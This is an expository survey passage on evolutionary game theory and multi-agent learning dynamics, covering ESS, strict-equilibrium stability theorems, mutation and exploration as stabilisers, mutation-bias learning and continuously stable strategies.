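Biologists had already studied this situation in animals. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that the ESS is likely to be mixed when a contest is symmetric. But in many contests the animals have different roles, such as territory owner and intruder. Selten's *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978, published in a journal in 1980) analysed contests in which the two animals always have different roles. As Szabó and Fáth state the result, a pair of strategies, one for each role, is an ESS exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

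Lecture notes by Geritz (2011) contain a short proof that an ESS must be strict in a game where players are either owners or intruders. Suppose a mutant differs from residents only in how it plays as an intruder, and earns the same in that role as they do. The second ESS condition could remove this mutant only if it did worse against other mutants than residents do. But an intruder always faces an owner, and mutant owners behave just like resident owners, so the tie remains and nothing removes the mutant. An ESS therefore cannot allow such a tie in either role, which makes it strict and hence pure.

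Geritz's version of the second ESS condition adds a mutant's payoffs in the two roles. Under a definition based on this sum, every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, because a mutant that changes its behaviour in only one role must not gain, which is the Nash condition for that role. *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) compares several ESS definitions and remarks that it is not obvious that this holds.

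The role doesn't have to affect the payoffs. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that when roles are only labels, the stable outcomes are the strict and symmetric correlated equilibria of the underlying game. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action from an outside signal and does best by following it as long as the others follow theirs. "Owners play hawk, intruders play dove" is an example. An animal that owns the territory half the time earns 1 on average, compared with 1/2 at the mixture. Two learners also end up with one hawk and one dove, but because they have no such signal, the same agent is the hawk every time.

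### Why the learners cannot all close in on a mixture

The saddle is an example of a general result, which can be proved by plotting each pair of learners as a point that represents their strategies. Many pairs that start close to an equilibrium, with slightly different strategies, form a cloud of points. If the equilibrium attracts everything nearby, the cloud shrinks towards a single point and its volume falls to zero. A learning rule that keeps the volume constant therefore cannot have such an equilibrium.

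Liouville's formula gives the rate at which the volume changes. For each coordinate, it asks how much the coordinate's speed changes when that coordinate itself rises slightly, and then adds up the answers. In hawk-dove, convenient coordinates are the log-odds w = ln(x/(1 − x)) and v = ln(y/(1 − y)). The replicator equations become

w′ = 1 − 2y,
v′ = 1 − 2x.

The speeds of w and v each depend only on the other agent, so both terms are zero and the cloud keeps its area. Near the mixture, it stretches by a factor of e^(t/2) in one direction and narrows by the same factor in the other. In self-play there is only one coordinate, with w′ = 1 − 2x. Raising w raises x, which lowers w′, so the cloud shrinks.

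The same holds in every game. An agent's expected payoff from an action depends on what the other agents do, not on how often the agent itself plays that action. If independent learners score each action by adding up its payoffs, as Hedge does, no score affects its own rate of change, so the volume of a set of possible scores stays constant as the agents learn.

The proof is harder for policy gradient, because the speed of each parameter depends on the agent's own probabilities. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that two policy-gradient learners preserve a weighted volume, which gives a region more weight the closer it is to the edge, where some action has probability zero. In hawk-dove, the weighted volume of a small region dx dy can be dx dy / [x²(1 − x)²y²(1 − y)²]. They conclude that no closed set of fully mixed strategies is asymptotically stable, which rules out both attracting points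 and attracting cycles in the interior. Play can only approach the edge or keep returning close to where it has been.

This argument shows that an equilibrium cannot attract every nearby starting point, but some can still lead to it, as they do for the identical hawk-dove learners. The argument fails when something other than payoff, such as mutation, pulls the scores back.

Bernasconi and colleagues also simulated two policy gradient learners in rock-paper-scissors, with a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 steps. In each of 50 runs, they started the first learner from ten nearby strategies. By the end, the ten had spread as far apart as two strategies can be. Bernasconi and colleagues call this chaos. The simulation shows that small initial differences become large, but it is weaker evidence of chaos in the underlying equations, because finite steps can push learners outwards by themselves,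 and orbits with slightly different periods would also drift apart.

### Only strict equilibria attract

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, applied the volume argument to a large family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader (FTRL). An FTRL agent keeps a running total sᵢ of what each action would have earned. It plays the mixture x that maximises

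Σ xᵢsᵢ − h(x),

where h is a penalty that stops the agent from jumping straight to whichever action is ahead. With an entropy penalty, this is exponential weights, which follows the replicator equation. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities, it gives projection dynamics, in which an action can drop to exactly zero and come back later.

Flokas and colleagues assume continuous time and agents that know the exact expected payoff of every action. Setting aside a negligible class of games with special ties, they prove that only strict Nash equilibria can be asymptotically stable, for any number of players. Earlier work had shown that strict equilibria are stable under these learning rules, so a Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable if and only if it is strict.

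The volume argument alone shows only that fully mixed equilibria cannot attract. To cover mixed equilibria that leave some actions unused, the proof removes those actions. Under the replicator equation, an unused action stays unused, so an equilibrium that attracts in the whole game must also attract in the smaller one. But the equilibrium is fully mixed in the smaller game, so the volume argument shows that it cannot attract there. Projection dynamics need a longer proof because unused actions can return.

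Strict equilibria are an exception because they lie at the edge of the strategy space, where scores grow without limit. There, a set of scores can keep its volume while the corresponding strategies converge. For example, log-odds between 0 and 1 correspond to probabilities between 0.5 and 0.73, while the equally wide interval between 10 and 11 corresponds to probabilities between 0.99995 and 0.99998.

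Softmax policy gradient is not an FTRL rule, so this theorem does not cover it, but the same conclusion holds for two players. The step of removing unused actions also works for policy gradient, which extends the result of Bernasconi and colleagues to partly mixed equilibria. Close to a strict equilibrium, each agent's best action earns more than the agent's average payoff, and every other action earns less. The best action's parameter therefore rises and the others fall, so the agents converge to the equilibrium.

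Defection in the one-shot donation game stays stable when agents learn separately because it is a strict equilibrium, meaning any other strategy earns less against it. An ESS does not stay stable if it relies on the second condition, which applies when a mutant earns as much against the ESS as the ESS earns against itself. Such ties are common in repeated games, where two strategies may behave identically until someone defects.

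### Noisy payoffs and sets of strategies

In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) proved a version of the theorem for FTRL with discrete steps and noisy payoffs, even when agents see only the payoffs of the actions they play. An equilibrium is stable and attracting with probability as close to 1 as desired if and only if it is strict. The probability cannot reach 1 because a run of misleading payoffs can drive a learner away from the equilibrium permanently.

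Agents with so little information, such as those using the algorithm EXP3, also add some random exploration. The step size and the exploration rate both have to shrink at suitable rates. For example, the step size in round n can be proportional to 1/n^p, with p just above 2/3, and the exploration rate to 1/n^q, with q just above 1/3.

In this proof, Giannou and colleagues use the fact that actions which tie on average rarely tie in any particular round. At the hawk-dove mixture, hawk earns 1 less than dove if the opponent plays hawk, and 1 more if it plays dove. Every round therefore moves the learner, so it cannot stay inside an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the mixture. The proof does not use volume, because random jumps do not preserve it.

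This makes the negative half of the theorem weaker than its continuous-time counterpart. The proof relies on a neighbourhood narrower than a single step, so even a policy in self-play would count as unstable, even though the payoffs pull it back towards the mixture. The positive half, that strict equilibria withstand noise, is more informative.

If a game has no strict equilibrium, these theorems predict only that play will not settle. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, therefore study sets containing some of each player's actions. Such a set is closed under better replies if, whatever mixture of its actions the players are using, every action outside the set would earn a player less than they earn now. They prove that a set, with all its mixtures, is stable and attracting exactly when it is closed under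 better replies. A closed set with one action for each player is a strict equilibrium.

For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action that always pays −2. Rock, paper and scissors never pay less than −1, so they form a closed set. Learners that start near this set almost stop using the fourth action, but the theorem doesn't determine how often they will play rock. With an entropy penalty and a constant step size, play approaches a closed set exponentially fast.

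| Theorem | Learning rule | Time and feedback | What attracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernasconi and colleagues, one population | softmax policy gradient in self-play | continuous time, exact gradients | every fully mixed ESS |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, two populations | softmax policy gradient, two independent learners | continuous time, exact gradients | no closed set of fully mixed strategies |
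| Flokas and colleagues | FTRL, including the replicator equation and projection dynamics | continuous time, exact payoffs of all actions | strict equilibria only |
| Giannou and colleagues | FTRL, including Hedge and EXP3 | shrinking discrete steps, noisy payoffs or the agent's own payoffs only | strict equilibria only, with high probability |
| Boone and Mertikopoulos | FTRL with penalties that keep every action in use, such as Hedge, EXP3 and Tsallis-INF, and "optimistic" variants that anticipate the next payoff | constant or shrinking discrete steps, all payoffs or the agent's own only | sets closed under better replies |

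All five results assume a finite list of actions and a separate score for each one, so they do not cover neural networks or agents that adjust a memory-one strategy. They also leave out actor-critic methods, which train a second model to estimate future payoffs and use it to improve the policy. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games* (2026) notes that earlier research often found such methods converging to deterministic but suboptimal strategies. This is consistent with the theorems, but it may have a different cause.

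### Could a better learning rule always reach equilibrium?

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no "uncoupled" dynamics lead to Nash equilibrium in all games, as Giannou and colleagues note. Dynamics are uncoupled when each player's updates don't depend directly on the other players' payoffs, which is normally true of agents that learn separately.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) dropped this restriction in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*. They allowed any rule, coupled or not, that is deterministic, continuous and memoryless, so that the players' current strategies alone determine their next ones. Their example is a game from 1986. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

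| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are Nash equilibria: all except row 1 with column 2, row 2 with column 1, and row 3 with column 3. Because of ties in the payoffs, one player can shift gradually from each of these equilibria to the next without leaving equilibrium, and the six paths form a closed loop.

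The proof uses the fact that this loop has a hole in the middle, while the space of all strategies has none. If the dynamics drew every starting point into the loop, they would have to deform the whole space into a thin ring around the loop, which is impossible without tearing the space.

The theorem concerns chain recurrent points, which are points that play can return to if it receives arbitrarily small nudges along the way. In this game, no rule of this kind makes the chain recurrent points exactly the Nash equilibria. Either play can keep returning to a point that is not an equilibrium, or it leaves some equilibria and never returns. This test is stricter than requiring play to reach some equilibrium from every start. A rule that moves the players in a straight line to one equilibrium, chosen in advance, would meet the weaker requirement but fail the stricter one, because it would move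 them away from all the other equilibria.

One objection is that such a chain of ties is extremely rare. Milionis and colleagues show that, without such ties, suitable dynamics always exist. Their construction picks an equilibrium and moves play directly towards it. Play slows as the players get closer to best replies, so it also stays at any other equilibrium if it starts there. But someone has to compute the target equilibrium first, which is believed to be intractable in large games, so the construction is hardly a learning rule.

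The impossibility result also extends to approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. This version holds for a range of games around the example, so it does not depend on exact ties. However, it only rules out dynamics whose chain recurrent points are exactly the approximate equilibria, so dynamics that always end at an approximate equilibrium can still exist in these games. The theorem also does not cover some rules that use random search and reach approximate equilibria almost surely.

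### Averages, cycles and sinks

If play does not settle at a Nash equilibrium, we might instead predict its average over time. For example, the replicator learners that circle the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors each play every action a third of the time in the long run. More generally, when agents have no regret in the long run, their average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would have done better by sticking to one fixed action.

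That guarantee can be very weak. Boone and Mertikopoulos discuss a game with actions A, B, C and D, where B always pays 1/3 less than A and D always pays 1/3 less than C. If both players choose B in half the rounds and both choose D in the other half, each earns 2/3 per round. Always playing A instead would earn 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, or 1/2 on average. Neither player has any regret, even though both play a bad action in every round. The average-play guarantee allows this pattern, although FTRL agents would not settle into it. We also can't tell from an average what the agents will do on a given day, which may matter more if some phases of a cycle are harmful.

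The cycle itself can be predicted only in some games. In two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) learners in continuous time keep circling, but their orbit depends on where they start, and different orbits don't converge to a common one.

Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore propose using the sink sets of the dynamics as the prediction. A sink set is a group of chain recurrent states that play cannot leave, even with small nudges. A strict equilibrium is a sink with a single point, and hawk-dove with two learners has two of these, one for each way of dividing the roles. Flokas and colleagues prove that, for FTRL rules that never drop an action completely, every asymptotically stable set contains at least one pure strategy profile, so researchers can start their search at those profiles. But a sink can be too large to be useful. In ordinary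 rock-paper-scissors with two replicator learners, it is the whole strategy space.

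## Can mutation or exploration restore stability?

Mutation and exploration can make separate learners settle at a mixed equilibrium, but the amount required depends on the game. Any amount is enough in matching pennies, where learners otherwise circle the equilibrium. In hawk-dove, where they move away from it, only a large amount works, and it halves the agents' average payoff.

### How mutation shifts the eigenvalues

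Under the replicator equation, a mixture cannot attract separate learners because a set of nearby starting points keeps its volume as it moves. Mutation shrinks that volume. It adds M(cᵢ − xᵢ) to the rate of change of each probability xᵢ, and a small rise in xᵢ lowers this term by M times the rise. As Bauer and colleagues noted in 2019, this subtracts M from every eigenvalue. An eigenvalue's real part is the rate at which a small deviation grows, and an imaginary part makes the deviation rotate. A rest point is therefore stable if M is greater than the largest real part that selection alone produces there.

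In matching pennies, suppose a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. Let a be the amount by which the probability of heads exceeds one half for the learner that wants to match, and b the same amount for its opponent. Close to the equilibrium, the replicator equations become

a′ = b/2,
b′ = −a/2.

Without mutation, the eigenvalues are ±i/2. Their real part is zero, so the learners circle the equilibrium without getting closer. If mutation occurs at any rate M above zero and half of all mutants play heads, the eigenvalues become −M ± i/2. The learners then spiral inwards, and their distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to e^(−Mt).

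If half of all mutants again go to each action, mutation changes the eigenvalues for two hawk-dove learners from ±1/2 to −M ± 1/2. Both are negative only if M is above 1/2. At M = 0.1, they are −0.6 and +0.4. A cloud of learner pairs then loses area but stretches into a thin line that keeps getting longer, because one learner in each pair becomes more hawkish and the other less.

Below the threshold, one learner settles on each side of the mixture, and they play hawk with probabilities 1/2 ± √(1/4 − M/2). These are 95% and 5% for M = 0.1, and 72% and 28% for M = 0.4. As M rises to the threshold, the agents' average payoff, 1 − M, falls to 1/2, but the gap between their payoffs closes.

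A mutation rate of 1/2 is high for these payoffs. Against an opponent that always plays dove, hawk earns twice as much as dove, yet an agent with this mutation rate would play hawk only 81% of the time. Doubling all the payoffs would double the threshold.

Exploration in Q-learning has a similar effect. If w and v are the two learners' log-odds of playing hawk, the entropy term pulls each of them towards zero:

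w′ = 1 − 2y − Tw,
v′ = 1 − 2x − Tv.

At the mixture, the eigenvalues are −T ± 1/2, so the mixture is stable only if the temperature T is above 1/2. The threshold is the same for softmax policy gradient with an entropy bonus (an extra reward for random play), because with two actions the extra factor in its dynamics changes only the speed of learning. Mutation and exploration differ more below the threshold. With mutation at M = 0.2, one learner settles at 89% hawk and the other at 11%. With exploration at T = 0.2, they settle at 99.3% and 0.7%, because the entropy term adds little to the probability of rare actions.

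Yang and colleagues proved that in two-player, two-action games, the Q-learning equations converge to a rest point at any positive temperature. In hawk-dove at a low temperature, that rest point is usually not the mixed equilibrium.

Hussain and Belardinelli found a related pattern in randomly generated competitive games on networks. Little exploration is needed for stability when one agent's gain is nearly always another's loss, but more is needed as the agents' payoffs become less opposed. The amount needed also depends on how many neighbours each agent plays against, but not on the total number of agents. Their formula for this amount is exact only in the limit of infinitely many actions, though their simulations of finite games agreed with it.

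### Mutation equilibria and mutation limits

Mutation usually moves the rest points as well. In their 2019 paper, Bauer and colleagues call a rest point of the replicator-mutator dynamics a mutation equilibrium. At such a point, selection and mutation cancel for every action, so

xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = M(xᵢ − cᵢ) < Mxᵢ.

Dividing by xᵢ shows that every action earns less than M above the agent's average. A mutation equilibrium is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain as much as M by switching. For example, the mutation equilibrium of the one-shot donation game includes a few cooperators.

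The position of a mutation equilibrium depends on where mutants land. Bauer and colleagues define the mutation limit to get predictions that don't depend on this. A mutation limit is a Nash equilibrium, or a connected set of Nash equilibria, that mutation equilibria approach as M goes to zero. This must hold for every landing point that gives each action some of the mutants. The limit is attracting if these mutation equilibria are asymptotically stable once M is small enough. They proved that every game has a mutation limit, but some games have no attracting one.

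Strict equilibria are always attracting mutation limits, and so is the mixture in matching pennies, even though it isn't strict. An equilibrium that has an eigenvalue with a positive real part cannot be attracting, because a small enough mutation rate M does not cancel the growth that eigenvalue produces. The hawk-dove mixture is therefore not attracting. It is still a mutation limit, since there is always a mutation equilibrium close to it, but at low mutation rates learners move away from that equilibrium too.

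At very high mutation rates, every game has a single, stable rest point. However, as M grows, this point approaches the landing point c regardless of the payoffs.

### Mutation-bias learning

In 2026, Bauer and colleagues turned these dynamics into an algorithm for separate learners, called mutation-bias learning. It adds one step to Cross learning. After each play, the agent also moves its probabilities a fraction αM of the way towards c. The agent needs to know only the payoff it just received. In the earlier example of Cross learning, the better action's probability rose from 0.2 by an average of 0.008 per play. If α = 0.1, M = 0.05 and c gives both actions equal probability, mutation adds 0.1 × 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.0015 to that increase.

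Bauer and colleagues proved that over any fixed period, the learners' path converges to the solution of the replicator-mutator equation as α shrinks. Their proof accounts for the randomness of individual plays, which many analyses replace with averages. If the equation has a single rest point that attracts paths from every starting point, then for small enough α the learners are certain to come close to it. Because their step size stays constant, they can leave again, but with probability 1 they return infinitely often. The approximation holds equally well from every starting point, so the learners are also likely to be near the rest point at any given time late in learning.

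This result covers all stable games. In a stable game, when players shift their play, the actions they shift towards do not, on the whole, gain payoff relative to the ones they leave. Formally,

(y − x)ᵀ(f(y) − f(x)) ≤ 0

for any two states x and y, where f lists the payoffs of all actions. Every zero-sum game is stable. Hawk-dove is stable in one population but not for two separate learners, because if one shifts towards hawk and the other towards dove, each makes the other's shift more profitable.

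The proof for stable games treats mutation as a change in payoffs. If each action earns an extra Mcᵢ/xᵢ, the replicator equation becomes the replicator-mutator equation. This bonus is large for rare actions and falls as they become more common, which makes the inequality strict. A known theorem then implies that there is a single rest point and that play converges to it from every starting point. By choosing M and α small enough, a designer can bring the learners as close to the Nash equilibrium as desired.

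Bauer and colleagues compared their algorithm with frequency-adjusted Q-learning and WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast" policy hill-climbing). A WoLF-PHC agent learns slowly when its current policy does better than its average past policy, and quickly when it does worse. They also tested a softmax version of mutation-bias learning, for which they have no convergence proof. The mutation rate and the temperature were both 1/20. In each run, all the players learned separately with the same algorithm.

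| Algorithm | Matching pennies | Rock-paper-scissors, 3 actions | 5 actions | 9 actions | Three-player matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation-bias learning | near equilibrium | near equilibrium | near equilibrium | near equilibrium | keeps cycling |
| Softmax version | near equilibrium | near equilibrium | near equilibrium | some runs miss it | keeps cycling |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | near equilibrium | near equilibrium | some runs miss it | some runs miss it | keeps cycling |
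| WoLF-PHC | near equilibrium | near equilibrium | near equilibrium | gets stuck near the edge | keeps cycling |

Mutation-bias learning was the slowest of the four algorithms in matching pennies, taking about 500,000 steps. WoLF-PHC was 1.2 times as fast, frequency-adjusted Q-learning 1.45 times as fast, and the softmax version twice as fast. In rock-paper-scissors with three actions, all four took about 700,000 steps. Mutation-bias learning needed about 750,000 steps with five actions and 900,000 with nine.

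Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the other algorithms might have succeeded with different settings. The softmax version makes larger random jumps than mutation-bias learning, so it may need a lower learning rate. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that these algorithms cannot learn the games. But they show that good results with three actions don't guarantee good results with nine, even though the larger game has much the same structure.

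In three-player matching pennies, player 1 wins by matching player 2, player 2 by matching player 3, and player 3 by not matching player 1. If a win pays 1 and a loss 0, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are −1/2 and 1/4 ± 0.43i. Small deviations therefore spiral outward, and only a mutation rate above 1/4 would stop this. A rate of 1/20 is too low, so the theory predicts that mutation-bias learning will fail, and a lower learning rate would not help.

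### Exploration when actions change the environment

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied actor-critic agents in games with several states, such as good and bad conditions, where current actions affect future opportunities. The critic estimates each action's long-term value, giving a reward one step later a weight of γ. The actor is the policy itself, and an entropy bonus of strength η encourages it to explore. If the critic learns much faster than the actor, each agent's action probabilities in each state follow the Q-learning equation, with η as the temperature and long-term values in place of payoffs.

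Without exploration, these dynamics preserve a weighted volume, so no fully mixed equilibrium can attract nearby strategies. With exploration, a mixed equilibrium is stable exactly when η exceeds the largest real part of the eigenvalues calculated at that equilibrium without the entropy term. As in Q-learning, agents that explore also forget an action's past advantage over a time of about 1/η.

One example from Geng and colleagues is matching pennies with two states. The agents swap roles between the states, and the game changes state whenever agent 1 plays heads. Without exploration, agents that care only about immediate rewards move in closed loops. When they also value future rewards (γ = 0.95), their paths are chaotic, and changing the initial probabilities by 0.001 eventually leads to very different play. With exploration (η = 0.1), all ten starting points tested led to the mixed equilibrium.

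Their other example is a prisoner's dilemma in which defection damages the environment. In the prosperous state, two agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. They stay in that state if both cooperate, but any defection moves them to a degraded state where both earn nothing. From there, they have a 5% chance of returning in each round, whatever they do. With γ = 0.9, an agent that defects on a committed cooperator gains 1 immediately and loses about 25 in future value. If the other agent always defects, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and doesn't prevent the damage. Without exploration, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both attractors.

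Solving Geng and colleagues' equations at the four exploration strengths they illustrate gives the following stable outcomes.

| Exploration strength η | Stable rates of cooperation in the prosperous state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 52% or nearly 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

Intermediate exploration removes the defecting attractor. Agents that mostly defect still cooperate now and then, and sometimes both do so at once. The prosperous state then lasts longer, which makes cooperation more valuable, so the agents cooperate more. Cooperation is the only stable outcome when the exploration level η is between about 0.9 and 2. Above that range, the agents can also settle into nearly random play, which is the only stable outcome above about 4.7.

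The required exploration is considerable. At η = 1.5, an agent would cooperate 34% of the time even in the one-shot donation game. Exploration helps agents reach a cooperative outcome that future rewards can already sustain, but it doesn't make cooperation more rewarding. Without those future rewards, it would only make defectors cooperate some of the time.

### Regularisation in zero-sum games

The entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from a uniformly random policy. Geng and colleagues point out that developers who fine-tune language models often penalise departures from an earlier version of the model instead. That earlier version serves as a reference policy, much like the landing point c.

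Researchers deliberately add such penalties, a form of regularisation, when they train agents for zero-sum games, where learners would otherwise circle the equilibrium. Since 2022, Abe and colleagues have developed several of these methods from the replicator-mutator equation. The main difficulty, according to Zhang and Stella's *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026), is that the penalty moves the point that attracts the learners, so the method has to move it back by weakening the penalty or updating the reference policy.

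Updating the probabilities with which mutants play each action can bring learners closer to equilibrium, as the replicator-mutator equation for matching pennies shows. With M = 0.1 and nine in ten mutants playing heads, the learner that wins by matching settles at 59% heads and its opponent at 44%. If the designer then has each learner's mutants play heads at the rate where that learner settled, the learners settle at 49% and 48%, much closer to the equilibrium of 50%. Repeating the procedure brings them closer still. But the designer has to choose how strong to make mutation and how often to update, which is harder if the payoffs change during training.

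Zhang and Stella avoid the penalty by using a different learning rule, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics. Write [z]₊ for z if z is positive and for zero otherwise. The rule is

xᵢ′ = [uᵢ − ū]₊ − xᵢ Σₖ [uₖ − ū]₊.

Under Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics, every action that earns more than the average gains probability according to its advantage, however rare it is, and all actions lose probability in proportion to their share. Unlike the replicator equation, this rule can bring back an action whose probability is zero. BNN dynamics have been known for decades to converge to Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games. But they are slow near the equilibrium, where the best action's remaining advantage shrinks roughly like 1/t instead of exponentially.

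Zhang and Stella compared their BNN method with two regularised methods, adaptively perturbed mirror descent and regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), in experiments with noisy payoffs. The games were variants of rock-paper-scissors and two simplified forms of poker. When the payoffs stayed fixed, the BNN method converged quickly and smoothly, but a regularised method sometimes ended closer to the equilibrium. When the payoffs in rock-paper-scissors changed every 1,250 or 2,500 steps, the BNN method adapted faster, and no single setting of the regularised method worked well in every case. The poker results were similar, though changes in the bet size temporarily moved both methods away from equilibrium.

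Noise limits the accuracy of the BNN method too, because an action that is no better than average often looks better, and the rule responds to the apparent advantage. Zhang and Stella prove a bound on how far from the equilibrium the learners end up, and the bound depends on the noise level. The rule also doesn't help outside zero-sum games such as these. Near the hawk-dove mixture, two BNN learners move at almost the same speeds as two replicator learners, so the mixture is still a saddle.

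### What the designer's settings decide

Lowering the mutation rate makes the result more accurate but slows learning. In matching pennies with M = 0.05, the learners take about 46 units of time to get ten times closer to the rest point. With M = 0.005, they take about 460. Bauer and colleagues suggest starting with a high mutation rate and lowering it during training, or tying it to how much each agent could currently gain by switching. They expect this to improve the trade-off but have not proved it.

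Which strategies mutants adopt can matter even when mutation is extremely rare. In a game from Bauer and colleagues' 2019 paper, two of one player's three actions have identical payoffs. Selection does not change the ratio between these actions, so it settles at the ratio in which mutants adopt them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, ALLC and TFT also earn identical payoffs as long as everyone cooperates. The strategies mutants adopt can then determine how many agents would retaliate against a defector, and mutation may even produce cycles of cooperation and defection.

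A temporary change in exploration can have permanent effects. Yang and colleagues give an example in which two Q-learners each choose between two actions. They earn 10 and 2 if both choose the first action, 5 and 4 if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. With exploration temperatures of 1 and 2, they can settle at a point where they choose the first action 5% and 14% of the time. If a designer raises the first agent's temperature far enough, this point disappears. After the designer lowers it back to 1, the first agent chooses the first action 99.7% of the time.

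Yang and colleagues propose using this effect to move agents to a better equilibrium. In the example, the total payoff rises from about 7.4 to 8.7, but the second agent's payoff falls from 3.3 to 1.5 while the first agent's rises from 4.2 to 7.3.

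## Is a strategy that resists every mutant also one that small steps can reach?

A strategy that resists every mutant is not always one that small steps can reach. When strategies vary continuously, a population can resist every rare mutant and still move away from its strategy if all its members shift slightly at once. The stability theorems so far could not show this because they cover only agents that choose from a finite list of actions. Such an agent's expected payoff is linear in its own action probabilities, and an ESS can also invade a population playing any nearby strategy, as Milchtaich (2017) explains in *Static Stability in Games*. But many policies contain numbers, such as a price or a bid, that have a nonlinear effect on payoff. Biologists clearly separated resisting mutants from being reachable only once they studied continuous traits with nonlinear payoffs, according to *Evolutionarily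 stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics through invasion fitness* (Van Cleeve, 2023).

### One payoff formula

Let a strategy be a single number between −1 and 1. A mutant that plays y in a population that plays x earns

u(y, x) = −ay² + kxy.

The constant a sets how payoff changes with distance from zero, and k sets how the opponent's strategy affects which strategies do well. Most smooth games look like this near an equilibrium, apart from terms that depend only on the opponent and so don't affect which strategy does best. The hawk-dove mixture is the case where a = 0 and k = −2, if x and y are the probabilities of playing hawk minus one half.

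In a population at zero, residents earn nothing and a mutant earns −ay². Zero therefore resists every mutant if a is positive, whatever k is.

A gradient learner compares only neighbouring strategies. Its payoff changes with y at the rate −2ay + kx. In self-play, y and x are always equal, so

x′ = (k − 2a)x.

Self-play approaches zero if k is less than 2a, which makes zero convergence stable. Eshel and Motro introduced the continuously stable strategy (CSS) in 1981 to combine the two properties. In Milchtaich's version, a CSS is an equilibrium strategy such that, from any nearby strategy, a small change towards it raises an agent's payoff and a small change away does not. In this family, zero is a CSS if a is positive and k is less than 2a.

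With two independent learners, the equations are

x′ = −2ax + ky,
y′ = −2ay + kx.

The sum x + y changes at the rate k − 2a and the difference x − y at the rate −k − 2a. Both shrink only if 2a exceeds the absolute value of k.

| a | k | Mutants in a population at zero | Self-play near zero | Two independent learners near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | lose | approaches | approach |
| 1 | 3 | lose | moves away | move away |
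| −1 | −3 | gain | approaches | move away |
| 1 | −3 | lose | approaches | move away |

### An ESS that small steps cannot reach

With a = 1 and k = 3, residents at 0.1 earn 0.02. A mutant slightly closer to zero, at 0.09, earns less (0.0189), and a mutant at 0.11 earns more (0.0209). Self-play that starts at 0.01 therefore moves away from zero and reaches 1, the end of the range, after about 4.6 units of time. It stays there because 1 is also an ESS. Nowak pointed out in 1990 that an ESS may be inaccessible, as zero is here.

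Milchtaich points out that a disturbance can be small in two senses, which is why a population can move away from zero even though zero beats every mutant. The ESS conditions concern a few agents that change their strategy by any amount while everyone else keeps theirs, whereas convergence stability concerns a small change by everyone. If a fraction ε of the population moves from zero to y, the average strategy becomes εy and those agents earn (kε − a)y². They do worse than the rest, however close y is to zero, as long as ε is below a/k, which is one third here. But in self-play each update changes every copy of the policy, so no majority stays at zero.

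Small steps can also lead a population to a strategy even when a mutant that jumps straight to it would die out. In Milchtaich's example, a = 2 and k = 3. Residents at 0.1 earn 0.01, and a mutant that jumps to zero earns nothing and dies out. But a mutant at 0.09 earns 0.0108, so the population can reach zero in small steps. A strategy that can invade nearby populations by a direct jump is called a neighbourhood invader strategy, which in this family requires k to be less than a. In *Evolutionary game theory*, Apaloo, Brown and Vincent compared this property with evolutionary stability and convergence stability. Only six of the eight combinations are possible, and the quadratic family contains all six.

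The difference matters for imitators, which can only copy strategies that someone already uses. Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel (2005) discuss it for populations with continuous strategies in *Stability of the Replicator Equation …*. A population converges to a CSS if its strategies fill a small interval around the CSS, but if there are gaps between them, the CSS generally has to be a neighbourhood invader as well. Unlike imitators, gradient learners create the intermediate strategies themselves.

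Even these conditions assume that everyone starts nearby. Oechssler and Riedel (2002) showed in *On the Dynamic Foundation of Evolutionary Stability in Continuous Models* that none of them guarantees stability if a small share of the population may start far away.

### Self-play as adaptive dynamics

Biologists study evolution by small steps with a method called adaptive dynamics. They assume a large population in which everyone uses the same strategy, and rare mutants that differ from it only slightly. A successful mutant takes over before the next one appears. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, give the resulting equation, which Hofbauer and Sigmund proposed in 1990:

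x′ = ∂u(y, x)/∂y, evaluated at y = x.

This is also the equation for gradient ascent in self-play, and *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) describes self-play as a form of adaptive dynamics. In both self-play and adaptive dynamics, one strategy represents the whole population.

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) sets out the two derivative tests usually used in adaptive dynamics. A rest point is convergence stable if the gradient falls as x increases through it. It is evolutionarily stable if a mutant's payoff, plotted against y, curves downwards there. The second test covers only nearby mutants, so a strategy that passes it may still lose to a distant one and fail to be an ESS.

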